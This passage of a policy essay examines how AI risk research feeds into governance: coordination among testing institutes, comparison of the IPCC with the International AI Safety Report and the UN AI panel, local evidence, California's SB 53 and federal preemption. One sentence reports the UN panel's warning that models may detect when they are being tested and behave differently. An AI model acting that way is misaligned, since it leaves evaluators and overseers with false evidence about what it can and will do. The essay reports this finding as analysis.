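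Institutes can get comparable results without sharing a laboratory or testing every model together. Suppose three institutes want to examine 30 models. If each examines all of them, they run 90 evaluations. If they divide the models without overlap, they run 30 but cannot tell whether one institute scores more strictly than the others. They could instead all test three of the models and divide the other 27. That takes 36 evaluations, and the three shared models would reveal a difference like the one in the 2024 reading test. The institutes would have to choose new shared models regularly, since a difference in method may affect a new model more than an old one.

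Institutes are more likely to find unknown flaws if they test in different ways. Each should write some of its own questions, use different grading models and try different attacks, and not share these until the search is finished. Language is a natural way to divide the work, as Japan's results showed. A university group in a US state could also help by testing open-weight models in its own way, provided it also ran the shared test. It would add very little if it only repeated the national institute's benchmarks with the same software.

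Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, recommends a similar arrangement for AI governance as a whole. He is responding to a call from more than 30 countries, led by Finland and Norway, to explore a new international institution. Komaitis would build up separate expert bodies first and connect them through common standards, as on the internet, where different organisations look after different functions.

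The comparison is helpful but makes the task look easier than it is. Incompatible scoring between two institutes is harder to notice than incompatible standards between computer networks, because both institutes still publish believable numbers, whereas engineers immediately see that network messages fail to arrive. For example, Singapore's first mathematics score looked reasonable until the other two institutes ran the same test.

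## International scientific assessments and the IPCC model

Even when institutes score models in the same way, somebody has to weigh their results against other research and tell governments what experts agree on. Climate scientists have done this since 1988 through the IPCC, which Frazier considers the more feasible model for AI. Two groups now write international assessments of AI that borrow from the IPCC, but neither asks governments to approve its text. Government approval gives the IPCC much of its authority but also causes many of its problems.

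### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC publishes full assessments every five to seven years. One part of the latest, the August 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, took more than four years, as the IPCC's own timeline shows:

| Stage | Dates | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Experts draft an outline and governments approve it | May to September 2017 | 13 chapters |
| Governments and other members and observers nominate authors | September to October 2017 | |
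| IPCC officers choose the authors | January 2018 | 234 experts from 64 countries |
| Outside experts review the first draft | April to June 2019 | 23,462 comments |
| Experts and governments review the second draft | March to June 2020 | 51,387 comments |
| Governments comment on the final draft of the summary | May to June 2021 | 3,158 comments |
| Governments approve the summary | 26 July to 6 August 2021 | 30 pages |

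Of the 234 experts, 198 wrote the report, drawing on about 14,000 publications. The other 36 were review editors, who checked that the writers took seriously the comments on their drafts from 1,891 experts and 47 governments. The 234 received no fee, and according to the IPCC, 41 per cent of them came from developing countries or countries with economies in transition.

The authors must answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and the answers later become public (IPCC, 2024). For this report, that meant 74,849 answers, or about 378 per author. The authors also state how confident they are in their main findings, using standard wording that reflects how much evidence there is and how consistent it is (IPCC, *Preparing Reports*).

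Governments discuss the summary of an IPCC report line by line until those taking part agree on the wording, and the scientists attend to make sure that no change contradicts the chapters. But governments accept the chapters as a whole, without negotiating the text, according to the IPCC. In 2021 the delegates met online because of the pandemic and spent 12 days on a 30-page summary. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021) called the online meeting unprecedented in scale and ambition.

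### What government approval gains and costs

A government that has agreed to every line of a summary will find it hard to dispute the science later. *Governmental approval*, a scholarly chapter, quotes two former IPCC officials, Chris Field and Vicente Barros, as saying that approval creates "broadly shared ownership" of climate knowledge. The wording matters because people reuse it. *The Politics of Approval*, another scholarly account, describes how sentences from the summary reappear in ministers' speeches, press coverage and climate negotiations.

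Government approval can make the summary less direct. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that Finland wanted the summary of the IPCC's 2023 synthesis report to call fossil fuels the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected during the approval session, and the sentence stayed out. Governments cannot rewrite the chapters this way, but few politicians will look for the stronger wording in a 2,500-page report.

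Government approval also takes time, but it is a small part of the total. In 2021, governments approved the summary 94 days after receiving the final draft. Most of the other four years were spent choosing authors, reading, writing and answering comments.

Governments can also hold up the work by disagreeing about procedure. At a meeting in Bangkok in March 2026, they failed to agree on a timetable for the next assessment, almost two years after the cycle had begun. According to observers cited in Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*, this had never happened so late in a cycle. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that a discussion of small changes to the IPCC's procedures also led to calls for a comprehensive review with no end date. The authors have kept meeting, but Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, said volunteers find it harder to plan their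 work without knowing when the reports are due.

Government approval of its summaries also did not keep the United States in the IPCC. American delegates agreed to the 2021 summary with everyone else, but on 7 January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the country would leave 66 international organisations. Columbia Law School's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026) lists the IPCC among them. About 50 American authors and reviewers were still taking part in April, so the IPCC still has access to American scientists despite losing the government's support. EcoWatch names the United States among the countries that weakened the 2023 summary, so the next summary could even be stronger without American delegates.

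### Dependence on a few donors

IPCC members decide for themselves what to pay. In 2025 the organisation spent 6.9 million Swiss francs and received 3.8 million, according to IPCC (2026). It covered the difference from its reserves, which fell to 14.7 million. An IPCC official told delegates at the Bonn climate talks that by about June 2026 the organisation had received only 19 per cent of its approved budget for the year (reported by the Pacific news agency PINA, 2026).

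The IPCC's secretariat projects that the panel's reserves will run out by the end of 2028 if contributions stay at their 2025 level and spending follows the budget. Skea told Inside Climate News that the money should last through the current cycle, to 2029, except in some "worst-case" scenarios, but the secretariat's scenario is fairly mild.

The missing American contribution is about two million dollars a year, out of a budget of about nine million. Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer who studies the IPCC, pointed out that five or six countries could replace it for less than half a million dollars each, so the shortage probably reflects a lack of political interest more than a lack of money.

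Poorer countries would suffer most from cuts to the IPCC's budget, because most of the money pays for their representatives to attend meetings. The secretariat's harshest option would move all meetings online and stop the translation of new reports. The IPCC could then operate on about three million francs a year, but it would be much less useful to an official in Senegal or Bolivia.

An AI panel could run into the same problem. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the UN's panel, gave it support from existing UN resources and invited donations. Its donors so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation. A panel does not need the large sums that Frazier wants for risk research, but being international does not guarantee it stable funding.

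### Two assessments of AI

The International AI Safety Report came out of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern machine learning, chairs it, and UK AISI provides the secretariat. The team published an interim edition in May 2024, a full report by 96 experts in January 2025 and a second by more than 100 in February 2026. Because a yearly report was too slow, it also published short updates on new capabilities in October 2025 and on safeguards in November 2025.

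About thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated advisers who comment on drafts of the Safety Report, but the writers decide its content. The United States took part in the 2025 edition, but Bengio confirmed when the 2026 edition was published that the country had declined to back it. An international assessment of AI therefore depends on the staff of a single national institute, in a country whose access to American models was interrupted that same year.

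The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more formal basis. An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General proposed it, according to Minkara (2026), and the UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 without a vote. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they must write one report analysing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, without prescribing policy. They may also write shorter briefs on particular subjects. Their mandate excludes military AI.

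The Secretary-General drew the list of members from more than 2,600 candidates, Newsday (2026) reported. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and all had to disclose conflicts of interest. On 12 February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the list. The General Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

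The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach" and said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel cannot make rules, test models or demand documents from companies, so the United States would not have had to cede any authority to it. The objection would be a good one against an international regulator.

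| | IPCC report, 2021 | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 234 | More than 100 | 40 |
| Who chose them | IPCC officers, from nominations | Chair and secretariat; governments nominated the advisers | Secretary-General; General Assembly appointed them |
| Governments' part in the text | Comments, then line-by-line approval of the summary | Comments through advisers | No approval |
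| Time taken | More than four years | About a year | Less than five months after appointment |

The UN panel chose not to adopt the IPCC's practice of having governments approve its summaries. In the UN's transcript of the launch of the panel's preliminary report, Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, said that truth gets distorted when people mix it with preferences, and gave the "political wrangling" over IPCC summaries as an example. People who had seen that wrangling had advised the panel to keep science separate from policy. Governments discuss policy at a separate yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presents its findings.

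### The preliminary report of July 2026

The UN panel first met in March 2026 and wrote its preliminary report in about a month and a half, according to its other co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The report came out on 1 July, and the UN has promised the first comprehensive one in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The preliminary report's topics range from crop forecasts to AI companions for lonely people, so risk research is only part of it.

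The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that companies design most of the safety tests for their own frontier models, and that government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share. It also warned that models may detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

The panel listed seven areas where it could not yet draw confident conclusions. For instance, studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make dangerous biological agents, but nobody knows how much this raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. No standard figures exist for the environmental impact of AI over its whole life cycle. The panel counted more than 40 types of instrument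 for governing AI but found little evidence about whether they work. Most studies of AI's effects come from rich, English-speaking countries.

A list like this is useful in Frazier's research-regulation cycle because it shows a government which studies nobody has done, but the panel has no money to commission them.

#### How the members handle disagreement

In the preliminary report's disclaimer, the members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, and none of them has to endorse every point. ("Unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".) At the launch, Ressa called the text "the minimum we all agree on", which, taken strictly, would make the disclaimer unnecessary.

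The panel reports where studies conflict, as on employment, but not where its own members disagree. Unlike the IPCC, it does not rate its confidence in each finding. A minister who reads that poor risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" cannot tell whether 21 or 39 members consider this a serious possibility. Britain's delegate had anticipated this problem in February and asked the members to agree on how to manage differences of opinion and to publish the procedure.

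Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A report limited to what every member accepts is a poor guide to unlikely disasters. Suppose 30 members put the chance of some catastrophe at 1 per cent and ten put it at 20 per cent. A sentence that all 40 can accept will say only that the catastrophe is possible, leaving out the most important fact, that a quarter of the experts are very worried. The panel could ask each member for an estimate and publish the spread without names. That would take days, and no government would have to approve it.

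The report also shows signs of haste. Its executive summary states that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but a later passage puts the figure at roughly 60 per cent of employment in the United States and uses 1940 as the baseline. An IPCC reviewer would very likely have caught the inconsistency. The AI panel plans to consult outside experts more widely for its later reports.

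### How old the findings were

A panel working at the IPCC's pace would be of little use for tracking AI. Experts drafted the outline of the 2021 climate report in May 2017, a month before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An AI report on the same timetable would have appeared more than a year after GPT-3, which nobody drafting the outline could have planned for.

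Both AI assessments are much faster, but new models still overtake them. Work on the first full Safety Report stopped on 5 December 2024, and it came out 55 days later. By then, its account of how well models could reason was at least three releases out of date, because Google had released Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released V3 and R1. OpenAI had also announced results for its o3 model, which did so well on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio added a note to the report. He wrote that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought such a result out of reach.

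One of the UN panel's main figures comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI. The top score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. The panel's data ran to May, so they left out at least one leading model that appeared before the report was published, which Anthropic released on 9 June as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At the report's launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked about these two products, which the US government had allowed to return the night before. The panel's case study of cyberattacks covered their predecessor, Mythos Preview, from April.

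Some of the research was far older than the panel's cut-off date. The panel cited RE-Bench as evidence that AI can contribute to AI research. On this test, AI agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. METR published those results in November 2024, and by July 2026 Anthropic alone had released at least seven newer models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The panel acknowledged that such results are "a floor, not a ceiling".

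Faster writing would have done little to make the RE-Bench finding more current, since nearly all of the delay arose before the panel existed. Government approval would have made every finding older by the time of publication. If the panel had added a final stage as long as the IPCC's 94 days, the report would have come out in early October, after the launch of Mythos 5.1. Delegates working at the IPCC's pace could have gone through the panel's three-page executive summary in a day or two, but most of the 94 days went on giving governments time to read and comment.

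Other findings will still hold after a new model is released. For example, developers know far more about their systems than governments do, and safeguards tend to be weaker in languages with little training data. A yearly report is a reasonable place for such findings, but a government that wants to know what the newest model can do should ask a testing institute.

### A voice for countries without an institute

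The UN panel includes members from many countries left out of technical cooperation. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, 21 of which neither belong to the Network nor are represented in it through the EU. Those 21 countries supply 22 of the panel's members. Eight panel members are from African countries, while Kenya is the Network's only African member. Citing UN trade officials, the panel noted that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

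This appears to have affected what the panel looked at. It reported that machine translation into or from Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people in Eritrea and Ethiopia speak, had changed "smallpox" to "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" to "intravenous insecticides". It also gave the example of an AI scam in East Africa that uses local languages and mobile money, which safeguards designed elsewhere may not catch. An institute in London or Washington that focuses on national security is unlikely to look for such harms.

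Nationality is an imperfect measure of representation, however. Rita Orji, listed under Nigeria, works at a Canadian university, and Adji Bousso Dieng, listed under Senegal, works at Princeton. They may know much more about the needs of those countries than colleagues from other countries do, but their appointments do not add researchers to universities in Lagos or Dakar.

A seat on the panel is also no substitute for the ability to test models. The panel wrote that most UN members depend on AI systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. Officials in Uganda and France can now read the same assessment, which is a gain, but only the French can ask a national institute to check it. In February China urged the panel to make building such capacity a "core issue". The panel can identify gaps in capacity, but it relies on others to fund the work of closing them.

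### No experiments and no access of its own

A panel depends on whoever can run experiments on the models, and this can include the company that made them. In its case study of Mythos Preview, the UN panel based its account of the model's discoveries of old software flaws on publications by Anthropic, which made the model, and Mozilla, which had used it to find flaws in the Firefox browser. The panel could not have checked these findings, though they may well be right.

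An AI panel has much less independent evidence to draw on than the IPCC does. Neither runs its own experiments, and defenders of AI panels can reply that nobody considers this a defect in the IPCC. But the IPCC can draw on thousands of studies by people who do not work for oil companies. Companies produced 91 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025, and they control which tests outsiders may run on the closed ones.

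A panel could make more use of what its members' governments already know. If UK AISI or the US testing centre gave it early drafts of their evaluations, it could cite independent results instead of a company's. The institutes would have to agree, and the US centre already depends on the White House's goodwill to publish.

At the launch, an AFP reporter raised the broader objection that the IPCC also mostly explained the science thirty years ago, and that this did not work. Many of its experts have since told governments what to do, and she asked whether the AI panel was limited by being unable to do the same. Bengio answered that the Global Dialogue exists to discuss policy, and that many scientists, himself included, give advice outside the panel. Ressa had said earlier in the briefing that avoiding recommendations makes the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. These answers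 explain why the panel stays out of policy, but they do not show that governments will act on facts they have no obligation to discuss.

### Two reports with a chair in common

Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. The panel cites the Safety Report at least six times, including for some of its most important points, such as the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on the goodwill of developers. It also takes the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from the Safety Report, in which governments must act before the evidence is clear or risk acting too late. A government that finds the same warning in both reports should not count it as two independent opinions.

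The overlap is less wasteful than it looks, because the Safety Report examines the risks of general-purpose AI in detail, whereas the UN panel also covers its benefits, its economic effects and human rights. The two also have different supporters. If the British government stopped paying for the Safety Report, the UN panel would still exist. The Safety Report could also outlast the panel, since the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's mandate in the session that starts in September 2027, only months after the panel's first full report is due.

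The two groups could divide the work more clearly. The UN panel could take its account of technical risks from the Safety Report and spend its time on evidence from countries that the Safety Report covers thinly. It would then need reviewers who had worked on neither report, since errors in the Safety Report would otherwise pass into the panel's report.

### Assessments without the United States

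The United States has left the IPCC, voted against the UN panel's members and declined to back the latest Safety Report. Climate science mainly loses money and political support as a result, but AI assessments could also lose access to the American companies whose models the experts want to understand.

The UN panel still includes two American scientists, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired University of Colorado professor. They can explain American research to the other members, but they have no power to open a company's records or a government's classified tests.

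The AI panels do not need governments' approval for their findings, so the United States cannot block or weaken them, whether or not it takes part. But it can ignore them more easily because it never agreed to the text. The IPCC's approval procedure would have given the US government more reason to take the findings seriously, but only if it had been willing to send delegates.

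## Local evidence and the path from research to law

Scientific panels and testing institutes learn little about what happens after a school, a court or a benefits office starts to use an AI system. In the United States, most records from those services belong to states, counties and cities. Some US states passed laws on frontier models before Congress did, so subnational research can reach lawmakers quickly.

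### What public services can show

Sanders (2026), in *States are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI*, describes how much of daily life US states oversee. Twenty-two states are the main regulators of workplace safety. States also administer Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, which accounts for about a fifth of national health spending. They license professions, supervise insurers and, with local boards, decide what schools buy. Sanders, who heads a non-profit that promotes AI safety in the states, describes no research by the states, so the essay indicates where evidence probably exists but not what it contains.

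The main advantage of these records is their size. Suppose an AI system that screens benefit claims wrongly rejects one valid claim in 200. A laboratory that ran 300 invented claims through it would expect one or two errors, too few to reveal a pattern. A US state that handled 400,000 valid claims a year would wrongly reject 2,000. Even if only one in ten of those claimants appealed, officials would have 200 cases to study and could check whether the errors fell mostly on people with two jobs or poor English.

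A US state can also compare counties that adopt the system at different times. Researchers can check whether refusals rise in each county when the system arrives, and use the counties still waiting to estimate what would have happened without it. Such a study captures mistakes made when overworked staff trust the computer, which a test of the model alone would miss.

Three public bodies have done related work:

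- **New York.** New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias. In December 2025 the state's auditor, the Comptroller, published a check on how well the city enforced this. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.
- **Amsterdam.** The city built an algorithm to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. An early version wrongly flagged foreigners more often than Dutch citizens, so the developers adjusted the training data. In a pilot on real applications in 2023, the corrected version wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often, and the city abandoned it. Journalists to whom the city had given access published the details in June 2025.
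- **Utah.** The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy chose chatbots for mental health as its first subject of study. In March 2025 the legislature passed a law that makes such chatbots tell users they are not human and restricts the sale of users' health information.

Amsterdam's study is the best evidence that local research is useful, because the new bias appeared only when the city used the algorithm on real applicants. New York's audit measured enforcement, not whether the hiring tools discriminated, and Utah's office mainly consulted people who knew the field. None of the three examined a frontier model.

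A local agency that has bought an AI system has little desire to find out that it was a bad purchase, so New York's use of an outside auditor matters. Privacy laws restrict the use of school and health records, and suppliers may refuse to explain how their products work. Local records would be much more useful if NIST or the Network supplied a common reporting form.

### Los Angeles smog

Los Angeles is the best precedent for local research that changed national rules. The city had its first recognised smog in 1943. LA Weekly reports that people suspected a chemical plant, and that in October the county appointed a commission to study the smoke. In October 1947 the county set up the country's first air pollution control programme, according to South Coast AQMD's *The Southland's War on Smog* (1997).

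The programme first targeted the wrong pollutants. Its first director, Louis McCabe, had come from the US Bureau of Mines and knew about coal smoke. He concentrated on black smoke, soot and sulphur dioxide, according to the history magazine Distillations. The county quickly regulated power plants, refineries and steel mills, but the smog stayed. Caltech's *Fifty Years of Clearing the Skies* explains that Los Angeles had a different kind of pollution. The smog that killed 20 people in Donora, Pennsylvania, in 1948 was yellow and full of sulphur dioxide, and London's was black with soot. Los Angeles's smog was brown and smelled acrid.

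Arie Haagen-Smit, a Caltech chemist who had been studying pineapples, found out why. In 1948 he drew a few hundred cubic feet of smoggy air, about what a resident breathed in a day, through the cold traps he used for fruit. He collected several ounces of brown sludge, which contained ozone. According to *Distillations*, this was puzzling because no local industry released ozone. Haagen-Smit worked out that it formed in the air when sunlight acted on nitrogen oxides and unburnt fuel from cars and refineries. *The Air Pollution Problem In Los Angeles* (Haagen-Smit, 1950) estimated that the city's cars burned about 12,000 tons of petrol a day.

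Car makers and oil companies opposed this explanation and sponsored their own research, according to Environmental Chemistry Group's *Arie Jan Haagen-Smit and the history of smog*. Meanwhile, county staff exposed their eyes to smog while colleagues timed how long it took for tears to form. By 1961 even the Air Pollution Foundation (1961), a private group partly funded by car and oil companies, had concluded that vehicle exhaust was the only remaining cause. The foundation claimed some credit for persuading California's legislators to control exhaust.

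California set the country's first exhaust limits, for 1966 cars, and federal limits followed for 1968 models. Ate Up With Motor's *Before the Muskie Act*, a history on a website for car enthusiasts, describes the county and state rules as the basis of the federal ones. It adds that California's early programme had many problems and was less successful than people had hoped.

Congress first funded a national programme of air pollution research in 1955, after Haagen-Smit had published his main findings, so the smog story does not show that a national laboratory looked for the cause and missed it. Los Angeles had a more modest advantage, a strong reason to keep looking when the usual explanation failed.

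Some AI harms may require the same persistence. A chatbot may fail in one language or school system in a way that testers elsewhere did not expect, and the people affected have the most reason to find out why. AI companies, like car makers, have an interest in disputing the findings.

But Haagen-Smit could sample the air without permission, whereas researchers need permission to study a closed model properly. Mountains trapped the smog over Los Angeles, so the county that paid for the research got much of the benefit. If a county found a flaw in a frontier model, most of the benefit would go to people elsewhere. Residents could also see and smell smog, while a person wrongly turned down by an AI system may never learn that AI was involved.

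Eighteen years passed between Haagen-Smit's first samples and California's exhaust limits. The delay was harmful, but the chemistry was still correct when the limits came. A finding about one AI model, however, could be out of date within a year.

### From California's expert report to SB 53

California has since shown that expert advice on AI can become law much faster. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Scott Wiener's first bill on frontier models. His veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), agreed that California should act but rejected a law without an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He asked three academic leaders, from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, to oversee a study. A draft appeared in March 2025 and drew more than 60 responses. The final version,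 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), came out on 17 June, and Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September.

Bommasani and colleagues took their account of AI's abilities and risks mainly from the first International AI Safety Report and tested no models themselves. They also used companies' own test results and lessons from other industries. Tobacco companies, for example, had suppressed research on smoking, and oil companies knew more about climate change than they told the public. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that governments should use companies' knowledge but have outsiders check it.

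AI companies already publish far more about safety than tobacco companies did, as some people who commented on the draft pointed out, but there were still large gaps. In a 2024 index that Bommasani and colleagues cite, major developers scored an average of 31 per cent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for openness about the effects of their models in use.

The experts backed no particular bill. The table compares their main recommendations with the final text of SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a public collection of AI laws.

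| Recommendation | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Companies publish how they assess and reduce risks | Requires this of large developers |
| Companies disclose where training data come from and how people use their models | Leaves this out |
| Outsiders evaluate the models | Makes large developers say how far they used outside evaluators, but does not require any |
| The law protects outside researchers who test models in good faith | Leaves this out |
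| The law protects whistleblowers, perhaps including contractors | Protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks, but not contractors |
| Developers must report harmful incidents, and users may | Adopts this, but officials need not read reports from the public |
| Lawmakers can update the rules on which models the law covers | Orders yearly advice on this, but leaves any change to the legislature |

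The law adopted most of the recommendations about what companies should tell the government and the public, but it left out or weakened those that would have let outsiders produce new evidence. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to satisfy opponents. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The lack of audits and of protection for researchers probably harms AI risk research more than the lower penalty does.

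SB 53 also departs from the experts' advice on which companies to cover. Bommasani and colleagues warned against relying on company size, since a fairly small company, such as DeepSeek, can build an influential model. They also thought computing power should not be the only test. SB 53 applies its strictest duties to developers that pass a computing threshold and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A small company with a very dangerous model would therefore be exempt from most of those duties.

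Outsiders may also struggle to tell whose models have passed the computing threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a May 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that only three models had. The true number is likely higher, because developers often keep secret how much computing they use. Bommasani and colleagues point to New York City's law on hiring tools as a warning, because employers decided for themselves whether it covered them and few complied.

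#### How much the experts changed

Most of the ideas in SB 53 predate the expert report. Wiener introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, more than two months before the draft report came out. His vetoed 2024 bill had already included safety plans, incident reports, outside audits, whistleblower protections and CalCompute.

They probably did help to make a narrower version acceptable to the governor who had vetoed the first. Newsom had asked for a scientific basis, received one in their report and signed a bill that fitted it. The text of SB 53 cites their work twice. When Newsom signed it, Wiener thanked him for bringing the group together, in a statement from the California Governor's Office (2025), but this is weak evidence because Wiener needed the governor's signature and had good reason to flatter him.

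The report also had an advantage over most research, because a governor had asked for it and a senator had a bill ready. The UN panel has neither. Even an excellent report may take years to influence a law if no politician has promised to act on it.

SB 53 requires California's technology department to give advice every year starting in 2027, which creates a small annual research cycle. The department has only one new manager for this work, so it will depend heavily on research done elsewhere.

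### How national and international findings reach law

The International AI Safety Report influenced SB 53 although the report's writers had no formal role in California. Bommasani and colleagues, the state's own experts, used it as their scientific starting point, and their work in turn informed legislators. The Assembly committee's analysis of the bill also quotes the report on the dilemma of acting before the evidence is clear. An international assessment can therefore affect binding law even if national governments do nothing with it.

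The EU has a more direct route for its own experts. Its AI Act puts the heaviest duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. But a scientific panel set up under the Act can send the AI Office a formal alert about a smaller model that may be dangerous, and the Office can then apply those duties to it without a new law.

National institutes have a less visible influence. UK AISI advises ministers, and has warned the prime minister about companies using AI to build their next models. In California, NIST guidance can affect companies without another vote, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety plans. If the federal government issues incident-reporting rules or guidance at least as strict as California's, the state's emergency office may let companies follow those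 instead.

This gives national research only a weak place in state law. SB 53 does not name any standard that developers must meet, so a vague explanation might be enough to comply.

Ideas also spread when the same people advise more than one government. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, was vice-chair of a group that worked on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, supported SB 1047 and then led another of the code's groups. CSIS uses these overlaps to explain why American and European rules are so similar, and doubts that the United States simply copied Europe. Because some of the same people advised California and Brussels, agreement between the two is not strong evidence that both are right.

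### Federal reviews and state test beds

OpenAI accepts that US states will pass laws on frontier models, but wants them to pass nearly identical ones. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), calls this "reverse federalism", in which matching state laws together form a national standard. Lehane argues that highly technical reviews should stay with federal experts, who have more money and expertise, as well as access to classified systems.

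OpenAI has an obvious interest in dealing with one reviewer instead of fifty. Lehane is still largely right about tests for weapons and hacking, because no US state can get classified information without the federal government's help. Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that US states could rely on federal institutes for standard evaluations. But California does not test models under SB 53, so Lehane's warning applies more to what US states might do than to what California has done.

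Lehane's division of work also leaves room for a lot of local research. OpenAI wants US states to keep experimenting with youth protection, electricity and education. Federal testing would not replace a study of what happens to pupils in Los Angeles or Houston when they start using a chatbot.

CSIS is more enthusiastic about the states and calls them "important test beds". It compares six state bills with the EU's code and with voluntary commitments by companies. The bills with the heaviest duties failed, including SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. Lighter bills passed in California and New York. Illinois then approved a bill that requires independent evaluation, a requirement that California and New York had both dropped.

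That is good evidence about which bills can pass, but not about which laws reduce harm, which would be hard to learn by comparing US states. If California makes a developer improve its safety plan, people in Texas use the same safer model, so Texas is not a valid comparison for what would have happened without the law. Similarly, New York requires some incident reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but the same company may report the same incident to both, which makes the effects of the two deadlines hard to separate.

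US states are much better places to test rules for users of AI than rules for its developers. If Ohio requires a human to review every automated refusal of benefits and Indiana does not, researchers can compare how often each state wrongly refuses people. States therefore have their best opportunities for experiments in the services they already run, rather than in frontier safety, where they have attracted the most attention.

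When laws differ, companies must meet several sets of deadlines and definitions, and several offices must each hire someone to read the reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that a federal scheme for reporting cyber incidents would cost billions of dollars over ten years. AI incidents may be far fewer, but sharing one register would still save money and give researchers more cases to study.

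### Attempts to override state laws

The federal government has tried several ways to stop or limit state AI laws. None had become a statute by the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

| Date | Attempt | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI regulation, in a budget bill | Congress dropped it |
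| December 2025 | An executive order to sue US states over AI laws and withhold some broadband money | No court has yet ruled on the main question |
| March 2026 | A White House request for a light national standard | Congress has not passed one |
| June 2026 | A draft House bill to override state laws on AI development for three years | Its two sponsors now back the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission proposal that some state AI laws must give way to federal rules | Still a proposal |

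California's expert report came out while Congress was considering the ten-year ban, as Government Technology's *As Regulation Ban Looms, California Issues Frontier AI Study* noted. If the ban had passed, the governor who had asked for the experts' advice might have been unable to use it. The three-year version would have been less drastic, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

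The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission can cancel a state law. Its case against the executive order is strong, since the power to override state law normally comes from the Constitution or Congress. But legal threats can influence states even without a court victory. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, and Colorado replaced the act before any court ruled. The new law relies mainly on notices to the public, and EPIC complained that it removed many testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change, but Colorado will now get less evidence about the systems that the old law covered.

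The FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in Congress, would stop US states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, apply their general laws, decide what they buy and make rules for organisations that use AI. On 19 November Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of the bill's two sponsors, called for federal rules to set a minimum, so that stronger state laws would survive. Her party takes control of the House in January 2027, which makes that version more likely. Somebody would then have to decide whether a state law was stronger than the federal one, which may be difficult if the state law demands faster reports but covers fewer companies.

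California has similarly restricted its own cities. SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risks. If Los Angeles discovered a new AI danger, it could still study it, but could not regulate the developers the way the county once regulated refineries.

### Whether state research would survive

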